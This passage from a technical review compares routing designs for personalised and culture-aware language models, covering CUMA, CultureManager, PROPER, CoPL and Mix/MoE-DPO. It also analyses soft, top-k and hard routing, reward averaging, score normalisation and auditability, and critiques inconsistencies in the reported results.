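Sun and colleagues used three benchmarks. On WorldValuesBench, the model predicts how a person with a given profile answered a multiple-choice question in the World Values Survey. The researchers sampled 500,000 answers from 65 countries. On Community Alignment, the model predicts which of four answers a user chose and also writes its own. On PRISM, it only writes answers. GPT-4o compared the written answers on both benchmarks with the base model's, and the win rate is how often it judged a model's answer to suit the profile better. The table shows percentages for Qwen3 8B, with win rates after GRPO.

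| Method | Survey accuracy | Community Alignment accuracy | Community Alignment wins | PRISM wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile in the prompt, no training | 34.9 | 32.8 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| One LoRA adapter, rank 64 | 40.1 | 38.5 | 65.5 | 62.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 45.5 | 49.5 | 68.5 | 65.2 |
| MixLoRA | 43.5 | 51.5 | 72.8 | 69.2 |
| HydraLoRA | 45.4 | 52.8 | 73.6 | 70.4 |
| CUMA, rank 8 | 49.0 | 55.4 | 76.5 | 75.5 |
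| CUMA, rank 64 | 50.6 | 57.2 | 78.2 | 76.8 |

MixLoRA and HydraLoRA are mixtures of adapters whose routers receive only the model's internal state. On the survey, CUMA's result was 50.64 percent, compared with 45.36 percent for HydraLoRA. With Llama 3.1 8B, the results were 50.46 percent for CUMA and 46.50 percent for HydraLoRA.

The single adapter is a weak baseline. On the survey, it scored about 5 points below full fine-tuning and also below P-Tuning v2 (45.0 percent), which trains only some extra input vectors. Both of those methods also use one set of parameters for everybody, so interference between cultures can't fully explain the single adapter's low score. Poor training settings may have contributed. Its accuracy on Community Alignment is the same to two decimal places for both base models, which looks like a copying mistake. Full fine-tuning is the better comparison, and CUMA beats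 it by 5.1 points on the survey.

CUMA's router receives the profile both directly, as a vector, and indirectly, through the internal state, because the researchers also put the profile in the prompt. Removing the vector while keeping the profile in the prompt lowered CUMA's survey score by 3.6 points, which is most of its 5.3-point lead over HydraLoRA. Other differences between the two systems account for the rest.

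The opposite test, called "without semantic routing", lowered accuracy from 50.64 to 44.26 percent. But in that run the researchers also replaced the profile in the prompt with a generic instruction to answer survey questions honestly, so the language model lost information about the person while the router lost information about the text. The larger drop therefore does not show that the router depends more on the question than on the profile.

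**New profiles.** On profiles withheld from training, CUMA lost much less accuracy than the other methods. It scored 48.10 percent, 2.5 points below its score with full training data, while the single adapter lost 7.7 points, HydraLoRA 9.1 and P-Tuning v2 14.5.

However, the baselines did suspiciously badly. The single adapter and P-Tuning v2 scored 32.4 and 30.5 percent, below the 34.9 percent that the untrained model scored with only a profile in its prompt, even though both baselines had trained on other people from the same cultures. The test also didn't measure performance on unfamiliar cultures, because every withheld profile belonged to one of nine cultural clusters represented in training.

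Sun and colleagues also report that CUMA better estimates the spread of people's answers. The distance between predicted and actual distributions was 0.188 for CUMA and 0.279 for HydraLoRA. They describe the overall figure as a sample-weighted average, but CUMA's figures for the nine clusters range from 0.197 to 0.281, and no weighted average of those can be 0.188. The accuracy figures are therefore safer to rely on.

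In CUMA, different demographic groups shared 76.4 percent of their active experts on average for the same mathematics problem, but 18.2 percent for the same survey question. Sun and colleagues conclude that CUMA shares parameters where people agree and separates them where they differ.

If two groups each chose two of eight experts at random, they would share half an expert on average. That is 25 percent of the two experts each group uses, or an average of 18 percent of all the experts either group uses. On values, two groups therefore share experts no more often than they would by chance. This could mean that each group has its own experts, or that the router reacts to small differences between profiles that have little to do with values. Measuring the overlap between people who gave the same survey answers would help distinguish these explanations.

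A map of the routing weights for 65 countries is also ambiguous. It places countries from the African-Islamic and Confucian clusters near each other, as sociologists' maps do. But the frozen model that encodes the profiles already gives related countries similar vectors, so even an untrained router might produce some of this pattern.

GPT-4o supplied the rewards for GRPO and also judged the results, so part of CUMA's win rate may come from learning to produce answers GPT-4o scores highly. CUMA's lead doesn't depend on those rewards, however, because it also led when trained with DPO on users' choices. On Qwen3 8B, the DPO version won 77.5 percent of comparisons on Community Alignment and 74.5 percent on PRISM, 6 points more than HydraLoRA on each.

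The judge also agreed with users' choices 83.3 percent of the time on Community Alignment and 89.8 percent on PRISM. In a check of 100 samples, five researchers gave CUMA a win rate of 74 percent, compared with GPT-4o's 78. The researchers judged whether an answer matched a culture's profile in the World Values Survey, not whether they or any actual user liked it. An answer that fits a national stereotype could do well under both procedures.

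The researchers measured latency only for the rank-8 version of CUMA, with one request at a time. It took 124.5 milliseconds to produce the first token, compared with 45.5 for a single adapter and 112.2 for HydraLoRA. It then generated 34.8 tokens per second, compared with 44.2 for the single adapter, so a 300-token answer would take about 8.7 seconds instead of 6.8. Most of the slowdown comes from using a mixture of adapters, since HydraLoRA, which also mixes adapters, generates only one more token per second than CUMA.

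### One adapter for each culture

A simpler design trains the adapters separately and picks at most one for the whole request. CultureManager, the system in Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026), works this way. GPT-4o writes search queries about a culture and a task, such as detecting hate speech in Arabic. A search agent summarises the web pages it finds, and GPT-4o turns the summaries into labelled training examples in the task's format. Each culture's adapter trains on about 1,000 of these examples.

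CultureManager selects an adapter by prompting the base model instead of training a gate. The prompt asks which culture is most relevant to the input, based on the input's language, expressions and context. The system then applies that culture's adapter, or no adapter if the model answers "Others".

The router identified the right culture more than 95 percent of the time on most tasks. It did worse on spam, which contains fewer cultural clues. The test was easy, because ten of the fifteen tasks use posts in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Spanish or Turkish, where recognising the language is nearly enough to identify the culture.

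The router also identifies the culture of the text, which may differ from the user's. If a Spanish moderator asks whether a Turkish comment is abusive, the Turkish adapter is the right choice. But if a Turkish user asks in English how to sleep better, nothing in the request indicates the user's culture, and the router receives no user profile.

CultureManager also provides some evidence on whether pooling cultures causes interference. It averaged an F1 score of 54.9 over the ten language-specific tasks, compared with 50.2 for the best baseline, a single model trained on all five cultures. That baseline used different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of routing. In a separate test with CultureManager's own data, training one model on all the cultures did worse than keeping the adapters separate.

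When a baseline model trained on survey answers from all five cultures instead of only the relevant one, its average score fell in four cultures and rose slightly in one. With an expanded version of the survey data, pooling raised the score in three cultures and lowered it in two. Interference between cultures can therefore lower scores, but the benefit of the extra data can outweigh it.

### Experts between the population and the user

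A national culture is a broad category, and individual users often provide too little data to train an individual adapter. *PROPER* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds groups as a middle level. It first trains one LoRA adapter on all users' data and merges it into the base model, then trains a mixture of group adapters, and finally trains a small adapter for each user. Each stage keeps the earlier ones fixed, so it only has to learn what they did not capture.

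Nobody assigns users to groups. Each user has a vector $u$, which starts at random and changes during training, and the group router combines it with the text's internal state $x$:

$$h = \text{softmax}(xM_g) + \text{softmax}(uM_u), \qquad w = \text{softmax}(h).$$

This formula limits how much weight the router can give to one expert. Each of the two inner softmaxes distributes a total of 1 among the experts, so no entry of $h$ can exceed 2. With eight experts, the largest possible weight is therefore $e^2/(e^2+7) = 0.51$, which an expert gets only if the text softmax and the user softmax both put all their weight on it. If they put all their weight on different experts, each of the two gets 0.24. The router therefore always gives some weight to the other groups' adapters, however clear the signal from the user is.

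In the last stage, a second router uses the output of the user's own adapter to choose among the group adapters again. The group adapters can then use what the user's adapter has learned.

The researchers tested PROPER with Llama 2 7B on LaMP, a benchmark of tasks with personal histories, such as tagging films as a particular user would. Film-tagging accuracy was 59.3 percent after the population stage, 70.1 percent after the group stage and 74.7 percent after the user stage. When the router received only the text, accuracy after the group stage was 65.9 percent, so information about the user accounted for 4.2 of the 10.8 points that the group stage added.

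The group stage also cut the average error in predicting product ratings from 0.250 to 0.196. It did little on other tasks. Accuracy at identifying which paper a user would cite fell from 67.4 to 66.3 percent, and scores for writing paper titles hardly changed. Films and ratings are matters of taste, which groups of people plausibly share, while a researcher's citations depend on the subject of the work.

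Group experts should help most where a user's own history is short. For the 100 least active users, PROPER's average rating error was 0.303, compared with 0.327 for a method that gives each user an adapter without a group stage. On writing titles, PROPER scored 0.522 on a measure of word overlap, compared with 0.472 for the other method.

### Choosing adapters from a graph of users

PROPER learns a user's vector from that user's own data. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) also uses the choices of similar people, including those who never judged the same answers as the user. For example, if Ann and Ben agree on one pair of answers, and Ben and Carla agree on another, Ben's choices link Ann and Carla even though they have no pair in common.

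CoPL represents such links as a graph. Every user and every answer is a node with its own vector, and each choice adds a positive edge from the user to the chosen answer and a negative edge to the rejected one. At each step, a graph neural network updates each user's vector from the vectors of the answers that user judged, and each answer's vector from the vectors of the users who judged it, using separate parameters for positive and negative edges. After several steps, Carla's vector contains information about Ann. The inner product of a user's vector and an answer's vector is the reward, and the network trains on the choices with the Bradley-Terry loss.

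CoPL uses a second model to score answers outside the graph. This language model outputs a reward and has one LoRA adapter shared by all users, plus eight that serve as experts. In each layer, a gate takes the user's vector and selects one expert. The adapters only change how the model scores answers, so CoPL still needs a policy to generate candidates.

The gate keeps the softmax weight of the selected expert instead of rescaling it to one, so an expert with a weight of 0.6 adds 60 percent of its output. Keeping the weight also lets the gate learn, because a weight fixed at one would give it no gradient.

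CoPL needs no further training to handle a new user. It averages the vectors of earlier users who liked some of the same answers, giving more weight to vectors that better predict the new user's choices. Suppose the new user has made two choices, and three earlier users' vectors give them probabilities of (0.8, 0.7), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.7). Multiplying each pair gives 0.56, 0.49 and 0.07. At a temperature of 1, the weights are proportional to these products, so they are 0.50, 0.44 and 0.06.

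Choi and colleagues simulated 10,000 users with an average of 8 or 16 labelled pairs each. In one population, half the users preferred short summaries of Reddit posts and half preferred long ones. In others, each user valued one of two or one of four qualities in UltraFeedback's answers. The PersonalLLM users each had their own mixture of tastes. The table shows accuracy in predicting users' choices with Gemma 2B when every user in a population supplied the same number of labels.

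| Method | Short or long | Two qualities | Four qualities | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for all | 49.6 | 61.8 | 56.2 | 62.9 |
| Poddar and colleagues' method | 49.5 | 61.1 | 56.0 | 70.8 |
| CoPL | 96.6 | 63.8 | 62.6 | 74.9 |
| One reward model per true group | 73.1 | 64.5 | 61.5 | – |

With a larger model, Gemma 7B, Choi and colleagues obtained a similar gain on the four qualities, from 56.8 to 62.9 percent. The models in the last row of the table should come close to the best possible result, since they are given every user's group and train on far more labels. On summary length, though, they scored 73.1 percent, although the task only requires preferring the shorter or longer text. The researchers blame the small base model, but CoPL reached 96.6 percent with the same one. Poor training is a likelier cause, so CoPL's lead over these models means little.

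With two qualities, CoPL was right 56.9 percent of the time on pairs where the two groups disagreed, compared with 49.9 percent for the single model. On pairs where they agreed, it was slightly worse, at 71.2 percent compared with 74.5 percent, so most of the gain doesn't show up in the overall accuracy. When the researchers made one of these groups much larger than the other, accuracy rose for the majority and fell for the minority.

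The experts contributed little. Choi and colleagues replaced them with a single adapter of rank 64 and gave the model the user's vector as an extra input token. Accuracy fell only from 62.6 to 62.3 percent with four qualities, and from 63.8 to 62.7 percent with two. When they kept the experts but learned each user's vector without the graph, accuracy with four qualities fell to 56.8 percent, about the same as the single model's. CoPL's advantage thus comes mainly from its information about users, as in Nowlan and Hinton's experiment with speakers.

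The graph network alone predicted users' choices between answers already in the graph with 90.0 percent accuracy on the four qualities. The language model's accuracy on new answers was only 62.6 percent. The information about users is equally good in both cases, so judging unfamiliar text is the harder part of the problem.

### Alternating updates for whole policies

Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025), in *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, train several policies and a router directly on anonymous comparisons. Each policy $\pi_k$ implies a reward, as in ordinary DPO, which gives the chosen answer a lead of $\Delta_k$. The probability of the observed choice is then the same mixture that MiCRo uses, $P = \sum_k w_k(x)\,\sigma(\Delta_k)$, where $w_k(x)$ are the router's weights. The logarithm of this sum ties all the experts together, which makes it awkward to train them separately. But for any positive numbers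 $q_k$ that sum to one, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\log P \;\ge\; \sum_k q_k \log \frac{w_k(x)\,\sigma(\Delta_k)}{q_k},$$

with equality when $q_k = w_k(x)\,\sigma(\Delta_k)/P$. These values, called responsibilities, are the same probabilities that scaled the updates of MiCRo's heads. With the responsibilities fixed, the bound separates into one term per expert and one for the router. Training repeats three steps:

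1. Compute the responsibilities $q_k$ for each comparison.
2. Update each expert by lowering $-q_k \log \sigma(\Delta_k)$, which is the DPO loss weighted by the expert's responsibility.
3. Update the router by lowering $-\sum_k q_k \log w_k(x)$, the cross-entropy between its weights and the responsibilities.

The bound equals $\log P$ after step 1, so any increase in the bound during steps 2 and 3 also raises the likelihood of the data. Mix-DPO, the simpler variant, uses the same weights for every prompt, and step 3 sets them to the average responsibilities.

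In the sleep example, suppose two experts give the short answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the router starts with equal weights. If the router receives only the prompt, the weights stay equal. If it also receives data that identifies a user as part of the short-answer group, the matching expert's average responsibility is 0.82 in the first round. Using that as the new weight raises the average to 0.91 in the second round, and further rounds bring it closer to 1. Bohne and colleagues propose giving the router such user data, but their experiments use only prompts.

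Their own expert update has an extra term. They define a combined reward $r = \log \sum_k w_k e^{r_k}$ for the whole mixture and derive a corrected reward for each expert,

$$\tilde r_k = r_k - \log\frac{q^{(r)}_k}{w_k}, \qquad q^{(r)}_k = \frac{w_k e^{r_k}}{\sum_j w_j e^{r_j}}.$$

Substituting $q^{(r)}_k$ into the formula for $\tilde r_k$ cancels $r_k$ and leaves $\tilde r_k = r$. Every expert therefore has the same corrected reward, and experts with the same reference model have the same best policy, so this objective does not favour specialisation. The three steps above avoid this problem because each expert keeps its own reward.

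The experiments used GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. In one, Mix-DPO trained three output heads on film reviews that automatic scorers had ranked for positive sentiment, informativeness or grammar. The heads' responsibilities for their matching kinds of data ended at about 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35, close to their starting value of one third. Mix-DPO scored higher than ordinary DPO on sentiment (0.654 versus 0.610) and grammar (0.241 versus 0.216), but lower on informativeness (0.326 versus 0.363). Fixing the weights at one third gave almost the same results as learning them.

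Three separate copies of GPT-2 raised sentiment slightly further, to 0.664. Their grammar score is 0.465 in the paper's main table and 0.232 in its appendix. The lower figure would make them worse than the shared model on grammar, so the experiment doesn't show that full copies are worth the extra storage.

The test of MoE-DPO, the version with a trained router, used prompts from film and book reviews, and the goal was always a positive review. The router started as a linear classifier that told the two sources apart about 65 percent of the time. The sentiment score rose from 0.603 with ordinary DPO to 0.639 for films, and from 0.648 to 0.734 for books. Training the router together with the experts, instead of freezing it, added 0.025 for books and almost nothing for films. Bohne and colleagues call the two sources user groups, but they are topics with the same goal. The test shows that two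 heads can divide the work by topic, but it doesn't show whether the method can separate people who disagree.

### How often the router chooses

The five systems make their choices at different points.

| System | Router's input | When it chooses | Can the expert change during an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUMA | Internal state and profile | At every token, in every layer | Yes |
| PROPER | Internal state and user vector | At every token, in the adapted layers | The weights shift, but every expert stays active |
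| MoE-DPO | Prompt | Once per prompt | No |
| CultureManager | Text of the request | Once per request | No |
| CoPL | User vector | Once per user, separately in each layer | No |

CUMA can use one pair of adapters for the first word of an answer and another for the next. The profile stays constant and steers routing towards the same adapters throughout, but the internal state changes with every token. This is useful when only part of an answer touches on values, but it also means that some of a user's answer may come from adapters trained mostly on another group's data.

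When a gate chooses experts separately in each layer, it is harder to match an expert to a group. CoPL's gate divides users differently from layer to layer, so no single adapter represents the short-answer group. Even ten layers with eight experts each allow about a billion combinations. In CultureManager, by contrast, the Turkish adapter is one file that a developer can test, replace or let users select by name.

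MoE-DPO's mixture is defined over complete answers. To sample from it exactly, a system draws one expert according to the weights and lets that expert write the whole answer. Averaging the experts' next-token probabilities with fixed weights gives a different result. If an answer about sleep opens with a heading for a long plan, the short-answer expert would still have half the influence on the next word, though it would rarely have written that opening. In the exact mixture, the weight of expert $k$ after the text $y_{<t}$ is

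$$\frac{w_k(x)\,\pi_k(y_{<t} \mid x)}{\sum_j w_j(x)\,\pi_j(y_{<t} \mid x)}.$$

If the opening is nine times as likely under the detailed-answer expert, that expert's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the rest of the answer stays consistent with its beginning.

In a dialogue, a router that chooses an adapter anew for each message might answer the first question about sleep in one sentence and a follow-up with a plan, although the user's taste hasn't changed. Switching adapters also takes time. Servers normally store intermediate results for the earlier conversation, and these depend on the adapter that produced them, so after a switch the server has to process the conversation again or combine results from two adapters. CUMA avoids this because it keeps each earlier token's results from the experts that processed it.

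None of the five systems makes one choice per dialogue, but an operator can make CultureManager or MoE-DPO do so by keeping the first choice until the conversation ends. This suits stable preferences such as answer length, provided the first message contains enough information to choose well. CoPL keeps the same experts for a user in every conversation. Its gate never receives the prompt, so the choice of experts, like HyRe's weights, can't vary with the topic.

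## Choosing between soft, top-k and hard routing

After training the experts and the router, the developer must choose how to combine the experts. Hard routing uses only the expert with the largest weight, top-k routing blends the k experts with the largest weights, and soft routing blends them all. The best choice depends on what the system blends, because reward scores, preference probabilities, adapter outputs and whole policies behave differently when averaged.

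### Four kinds of average

Suppose the question about sleep has three possible answers: the short answer (A), the plan (B) and a medium-length note (C). Group 1 values them at 1, 0 and 0.6, and group 2 at 0, 1 and 0.6. With equal weights, A and B each average 0.5 and C averages 0.6, so a system that averages reward scores picks C.

Averaging preference probabilities can give a different winner from averaging scores. Suppose people choose so consistently that a lead of 0.1 on this scale equals one point in the Bradley-Terry model. Group 1 then prefers C to A with probability 0.018, and group 2 with probability 0.998. At weights of 0.55 and 0.45, C has the higher average score, 0.60 compared with 0.55 for A, but the average probability that a user prefers C to A is only 0.46, so A wins. Averaging probabilities works almost like a majority vote, while averaging scores also counts how much each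 group gains or loses.

For whole policies, the counterpart of averaging rewards is multiplication. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, start from policies that are each optimal for their own reward and share a starting model and a penalty strength $\beta$. If the weights sum to one, the best policy for the weighted average of the rewards is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{w_k}.$$

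A mixture of policies, as in MoE-DPO, instead adds the probabilities, $\sum_k w_k \pi_k(y \mid x)$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the starting model considers the three answers equally likely. Group 1's policy then produces A 98.2 percent of the time and C 1.8 percent. An equal mixture of the two groups' policies also produces C 1.8 percent of the time, but their product produces C 57.6 percent of the time.

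Bohne and colleagues combine the rewards as $\log \sum_k w_k e^{r_k}$, which depends mostly on the score from the group that likes an answer most. This ranks the compromise, C, last with 6 Bradley-Terry points, while A and B get 9.3 each.

The outputs of blended adapters are the hardest to predict. The router's weights scale each adapter's change to a layer, but later layers transform the blended result nonlinearly, so no simple formula links the blended model's answers to those each adapter would produce alone.

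### A compromise or a best guess

Suppose A is worth 1 to group 1 and 0 to group 2, B is worth the reverse, and C is worth 0.6 to both. The router gives a user probability $q \geq 0.5$ of belonging to group 1, and it is calibrated, meaning that it is right as often as its probabilities imply. Hard routing shows the user A and earns $q$ on average. If the system instead averages the two groups' rewards, weighted by the router's probabilities, A scores $q$, B scores $1-q$ and C scores 0.6. It therefore picks C when $q$ is below 0.6 and A when $q$ is above 0.6, and on average earns the larger of $q$ and 0.6.

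Drawing one policy at random according to the weights does worse. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) explains that the expected reward of a mixture of policies is the weighted average of its components' expected rewards. If each group's policy writes only that group's favourite, the mixture's expected reward is $q^2 + (1-q)^2$.

| Router's probability $q$ | Hard routing | Averaged rewards | Random draw by weight |
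|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Averaging rewards never does worse in expectation than hard routing here, or with any number of groups. An answer's weighted score is its expected value under the router's weights, and averaging picks the candidate with the highest score, which hard routing may not. Top-k routing loses part of this advantage. If three groups have weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, top-2 routing rescales the first two to 0.53 and 0.47 and drops the third, even though the user has a 25% chance of belonging to it.

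The gain depends on C being a good compromise. If C were worth 0.5 or less to both groups, averaging would never score it above the best alternative, and soft and hard routing would pick the same answer. The policy also has to generate C as a candidate.

Calibration also matters, and in this example underconfidence does more harm than overconfidence. Suppose the router is 55 percent confident about users it classifies correctly 90 percent of the time. Soft routing shows them C and earns 0.6, while hard routing earns 0.9. If the router is instead 90 percent confident but right 55 percent of the time, both methods show A and earn 0.55. Underconfidence is a realistic risk because training losses such as MiCRo's first-stage objective favor nearly equal weights.

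### Putting the scores on a common scale

The argument also assumes that a point from one head is worth as much as a point from another, which training the heads separately doesn't guarantee. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry likelihood depends only on the ratio of the reward weights to the choice temperature, which measures how inconsistently people choose. A group that chooses more consistently therefore gets a head with larger scores, whether or not its members care more about the answer.

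Suppose group 2's head learns values of 0, 2 and 1.2 for this reason, although its members care no more than group 1's. At $q = 0.55$, the averages are 0.55 for A, 0.90 for B and 0.87 for C. The system picks B, the favourite of the less likely group, and gets a true expected reward of 0.45, whereas hard routing would have got 0.55.

The same problem occurs in practice. *Two is better than one* (2026) combined two training rewards for a language model, one between 0 and 1 and the other on a different scale. Adding them before normalising lowered the model's accuracy, and one reward contributed about ten times as much to the gradient as the other.

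One remedy is to normalise each head's scores over the candidate answers to the same prompt, as *DARC* (2026) does for reward models:

$$\tilde r_k(x,y) = \frac{r_k(x,y) - \text{mean}_{y'}\, r_k(x,y')}{\text{std}_{y'}\, r_k(x,y')}.$$

In the example, normalising restores the switch from C to A at $q = 0.6$, but it also erases real differences in how much people care. If group 2 were nearly indifferent, with true values of 0, 0.1 and 0.06, the formula would stretch those values until group 2 had as much influence as group 1. The system would then show C at $q = 0.55$, although A has the higher expected value. Pairwise choices can't distinguish a group that cares more from one that chooses more consistently, so normalising means choosing to give every group equal influence.

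Poddar and colleagues found that reward scales can also vary widely between individual users, which makes it harder to train one policy for all of them. They use a pairwise classification scheme to bound the rewards. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that comparing scores across domains has no sound basis if no training comparison links them. A head trained on separate comparisons about cooking and about code may rank answers well within each topic, but its scores don't show which topic its group cares about more.

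### Why the argument stops at adapters

Averaging rewards only affects which finished answer is shown, while averaging adapters creates a new model that may write answers neither group's expert would. An equal blend of a short-answer adapter and a detailed-answer adapter might produce a medium-length answer, but averaging does not guarantee it.

Blending also weakens the adapters. *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (Molavi, Su and colleagues, 2026) points out that an adapter trained alone always acts at full strength, so a weight of 0.5 halves the change it learned. Hamidieh and colleagues found that training on different rewards changed a model's parameters in nearly orthogonal directions. If the changes are orthogonal and equally large, averaging them moves the model back towards the base model. An equal average of two changes is 71 percent as large as one change, and an average of eight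 is 35 percent as large.

Averaging the adapters' $B$ and $A$ matrices separately can also fail, because it is not equivalent to averaging their outputs. Averaging outputs with fixed weights is equivalent to averaging the products $B_kA_k$. Suppose one adapter has matrices $B$ and $A$ and another has $-B$ and $-A$. Both compute the same change, $BAh$, but averaging their matrices with equal weights gives zero, so the merged adapter makes no change.

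Molavi and colleagues tested ways to combine five adapters trained separately on mathematics, science questions, medicine, reading comprehension and grammar. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best adapter, scaled by its weight | 65.7 | 77.7 |
| Best two adapters, weights rescaled to sum to one | 70.8 | 78.3 |
| One adapter per token at full strength | 72.1 | 79.8 |
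| One adapter per prompt at full strength | 72.8 | 79.9 |

The first two rows use an existing method that continues to train the adapters, while the last two keep them frozen, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of soft versus hard routing. It does suggest that scaling down a single adapter hurts performance. The simplest method, a small classifier that picks one adapter for the whole prompt, scored highest. It identified the domain correctly 99.7 percent of the time, but identifying a domain is far easier than recognising a user's tastes. On prompts that combined a mathematics problem with a reading question, choosing an adapter for each token scored 66.0 percent, compared with 62.8 percent for choosing one for the whole prompt.

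Molavi and colleagues also argue that top-2 routing nearly amounts to choosing one adapter, because the larger of the two weights averaged 0.71. But the larger weight can't fall below 0.5, and it would average 0.75 if it were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The second adapter still supplies 29 percent of the blend on average.

### CUMA's test of soft against top-2 routing

Sun and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on adapters for different groups of people. They retrained CUMA on Qwen3 8B with all eight adapters, instead of two, active at every token.

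| Measure | Top-2 routing | Soft routing |
|---|---|---|
| Survey accuracy (WorldValuesBench) | 50.64% | 48.08% |
| Distance from people's actual answers (lower is better) | 0.188 | 0.227 |
| Community Alignment win rate | 78.2% | 73.0% |
| PRISM win rate | 76.8% | 71.0% |

The same table gives CUMA a Community Alignment accuracy of 52.45 percent and an F1 score of 50.10, while the main results give 57.20 and 44.80. The main results list 52.45 for Llama 3.1 8B, so its use for CUMA is probably a copying mistake. The paper gives no corresponding figures for soft routing, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison above.

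With soft routing, CUMA kept about half of its lead over HydraLoRA on the survey but lost nearly all of it on written answers. There, it did slightly worse than HydraLoRA on Community Alignment and slightly better on PRISM.

Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to gradient interference, because with soft routing every example updates all eight adapters instead of two per token. This is plausible, but soft weights can also become very uneven, and an adapter with a weight of 0.01 receives only a very small update. The paper's derivation of how routing solves the problem requires only that the right group's weight be close to one and the others close to zero. A soft router can learn such weights, and so can separate cultures, but the result indicates that training didn't produce those weights.

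The test changed several things at once. The soft version blends eight adapters both in training and at inference, so the harm could come from interference between gradients or from the blending itself. Running the top-2-trained model with all eight adapters, and the soft-trained model with only two, would help separate these causes.

The load-balancing loss is another possible cause. For each expert, it multiplies how often the router selects that expert by the expert's average weight, then adds up the results. Soft routing always selects all eight experts, so the frequencies are equal and the sum is constant. If the soft run kept this formula, it trained without effective load balancing. In a different test, without the profile vector, removing the loss lowered survey accuracy by 1.8 points, not much less than the 2.6 points lost with soft routing.

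The survey test contains roughly 45,000 answers, so sampling error can't explain the gap, but the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. The comparison also provides no evidence about hard routing, because top-2 routing is still a blend.

### Soft routing in robot control

*PrefMoE* argues for soft routing among reward experts. Four experts score recordings of robot movements, and a router computes one set of weights for each recording. The researchers chose soft routing because it lets gradients flow through every expert and because one movement can involve several criteria, such as stability and speed.

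Robots were trained on rewards learned by the multi-expert model and by the same architecture with a single expert. Using multiple experts raised the average score from 77.4 to 84.3 on walking and running tasks and from 48.6 to 55.0 on mazes. On manipulation tasks, the success rate rose from 73.4 to 74.6 percent, which is within the variation between runs. The advantage on walking and running was negligible when 10 people had labeled the data and largest with 100, as expected if the experts capture disagreement between labelers.

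According to *PrefMoE*, the weights were nearly equal and the extra experts brought no benefit on tasks where people judged movements similarly. On opening a door, its model succeeded 74.7 percent of the time, compared with 80.8 percent for the single expert. The paper gives the same explanation for a narrow loss on the medium-sized maze, but its results table shows its model ahead there, by 65.1 to 60.4.

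*PrefMoE*'s results support using several experts over one, but the study didn't test top-k or hard routing. Its router receives only the movement, not the identity of the person who judged it, so it can't adapt the reward to a particular person. The results don't contradict CUMA's, because *PrefMoE* averages scores while CUMA blends changes inside a language model.

*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which each kind of routing should predict better. Hard routing suits problems where each region of the input space has one clearly best expert. A soft router with finite scores can't exactly reproduce the sharp boundaries between such regions. But where a blend predicts better than any single expert, hard routing has an error that more data can't remove.

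Blending experts helps when the router can't tell two equally large groups apart. If the groups' experts predict 0.9 and 0.1, an equal blend gives the correct 0.5, while either expert alone is off by 0.4.

### Compute, training and audits

Soft routing adds almost no computation when the reward heads share a model, but averaging separate reward models requires running all of them. Wu and Lu avoid this by choosing one model for each pair of answers, which also gave better results than combining the models in their tests. However, they route by reliability, not by preference group.

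Adapters require an intermediate amount of computation. On a square matrix with 4,096 rows, eight adapters of rank 64 add 25 percent to the computation and two add 6 percent, but all eight have to stay in memory even if only two are used. Multiplying whole policies takes the most computation, because the method Hamidieh and colleagues use requires every policy's probabilities at every token. This token-by-token method also only approximates the product over complete answers. Drawing one policy from a mixture instead requires running only that policy.

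Hard routing is harder to train by gradient descent. As with CoPL's gate, rescaling the chosen adapter's weight to one gives the router no gradient, while leaving it below one weakens the adapter. Molavi and colleagues use a straight-through estimator, which applies the chosen adapter at full strength but computes the gradient as if the weights were soft. In their formulation, that gradient depends on every adapter's output, so hard routing saves computation only after training. A developer who already has group labels can avoid the problem by training the router on them as an ordinary classifier.

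A hard choice made once per request is the easiest to audit, because the operator can record which expert produced the answer and rerun that expert. Choosing only a few experts doesn't make auditing much easier if the router chooses at every token. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, CUMA makes at least 10,800 selections for a 300-token answer. Averaging rewards produces a short record of weights and scores, but it may be impossible to attribute the result to a single expert. In the three-answer example, C can win although neither head ranks it first.

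Hard routing can also change its behaviour abruptly. If two experts' raw scores are 1.01 and 0.99, a change in wording that reverses them switches the expert completely, while soft routing's weights move by only 0.01. Top-2 routing has smaller jumps than hard routing. With scores of 2, 1 and 0.99, the second expert has a weight of 0.27, so swapping it for the third replaces about a quarter of the blend. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) shows that a sharply tuned soft router differs substantially from a hard one only in a thin layer around the boundaries where the selected expert changes. These jumps matter more when many users are near a boundary, as new users with two or three recorded choices often are. An operator can reduce the switching by changing experts only when the new one leads by a clear margin.

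### Matching the method to the experts

For reward heads on a shared model, soft routing is the best default, provided the developer has checked the router's calibration and decided how to scale the heads. It is most useful when the router splits its probability between two groups and at least one candidate response is acceptable to both. If the router ranks the groups reliably but its probabilities are far too close to even, hard routing is safer until the developer recalibrates the router.

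CUMA's result is a reason to try top-2 routing first when adapters are trained together with their router, although it comes from one system and one base model. Hard routing, which picks one expert per request, suits separately trained adapters and whole policies, especially when an operator has to explain which expert produced an answer.

A system can also use both methods. Each group's policy and the shared base model generate candidate answers, and the system uses averaged rewards to choose among them. This requires several generations per request, but it lets the system choose between a short answer, a plan and possibly a compromise.

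## Detecting and preventing expert collapse

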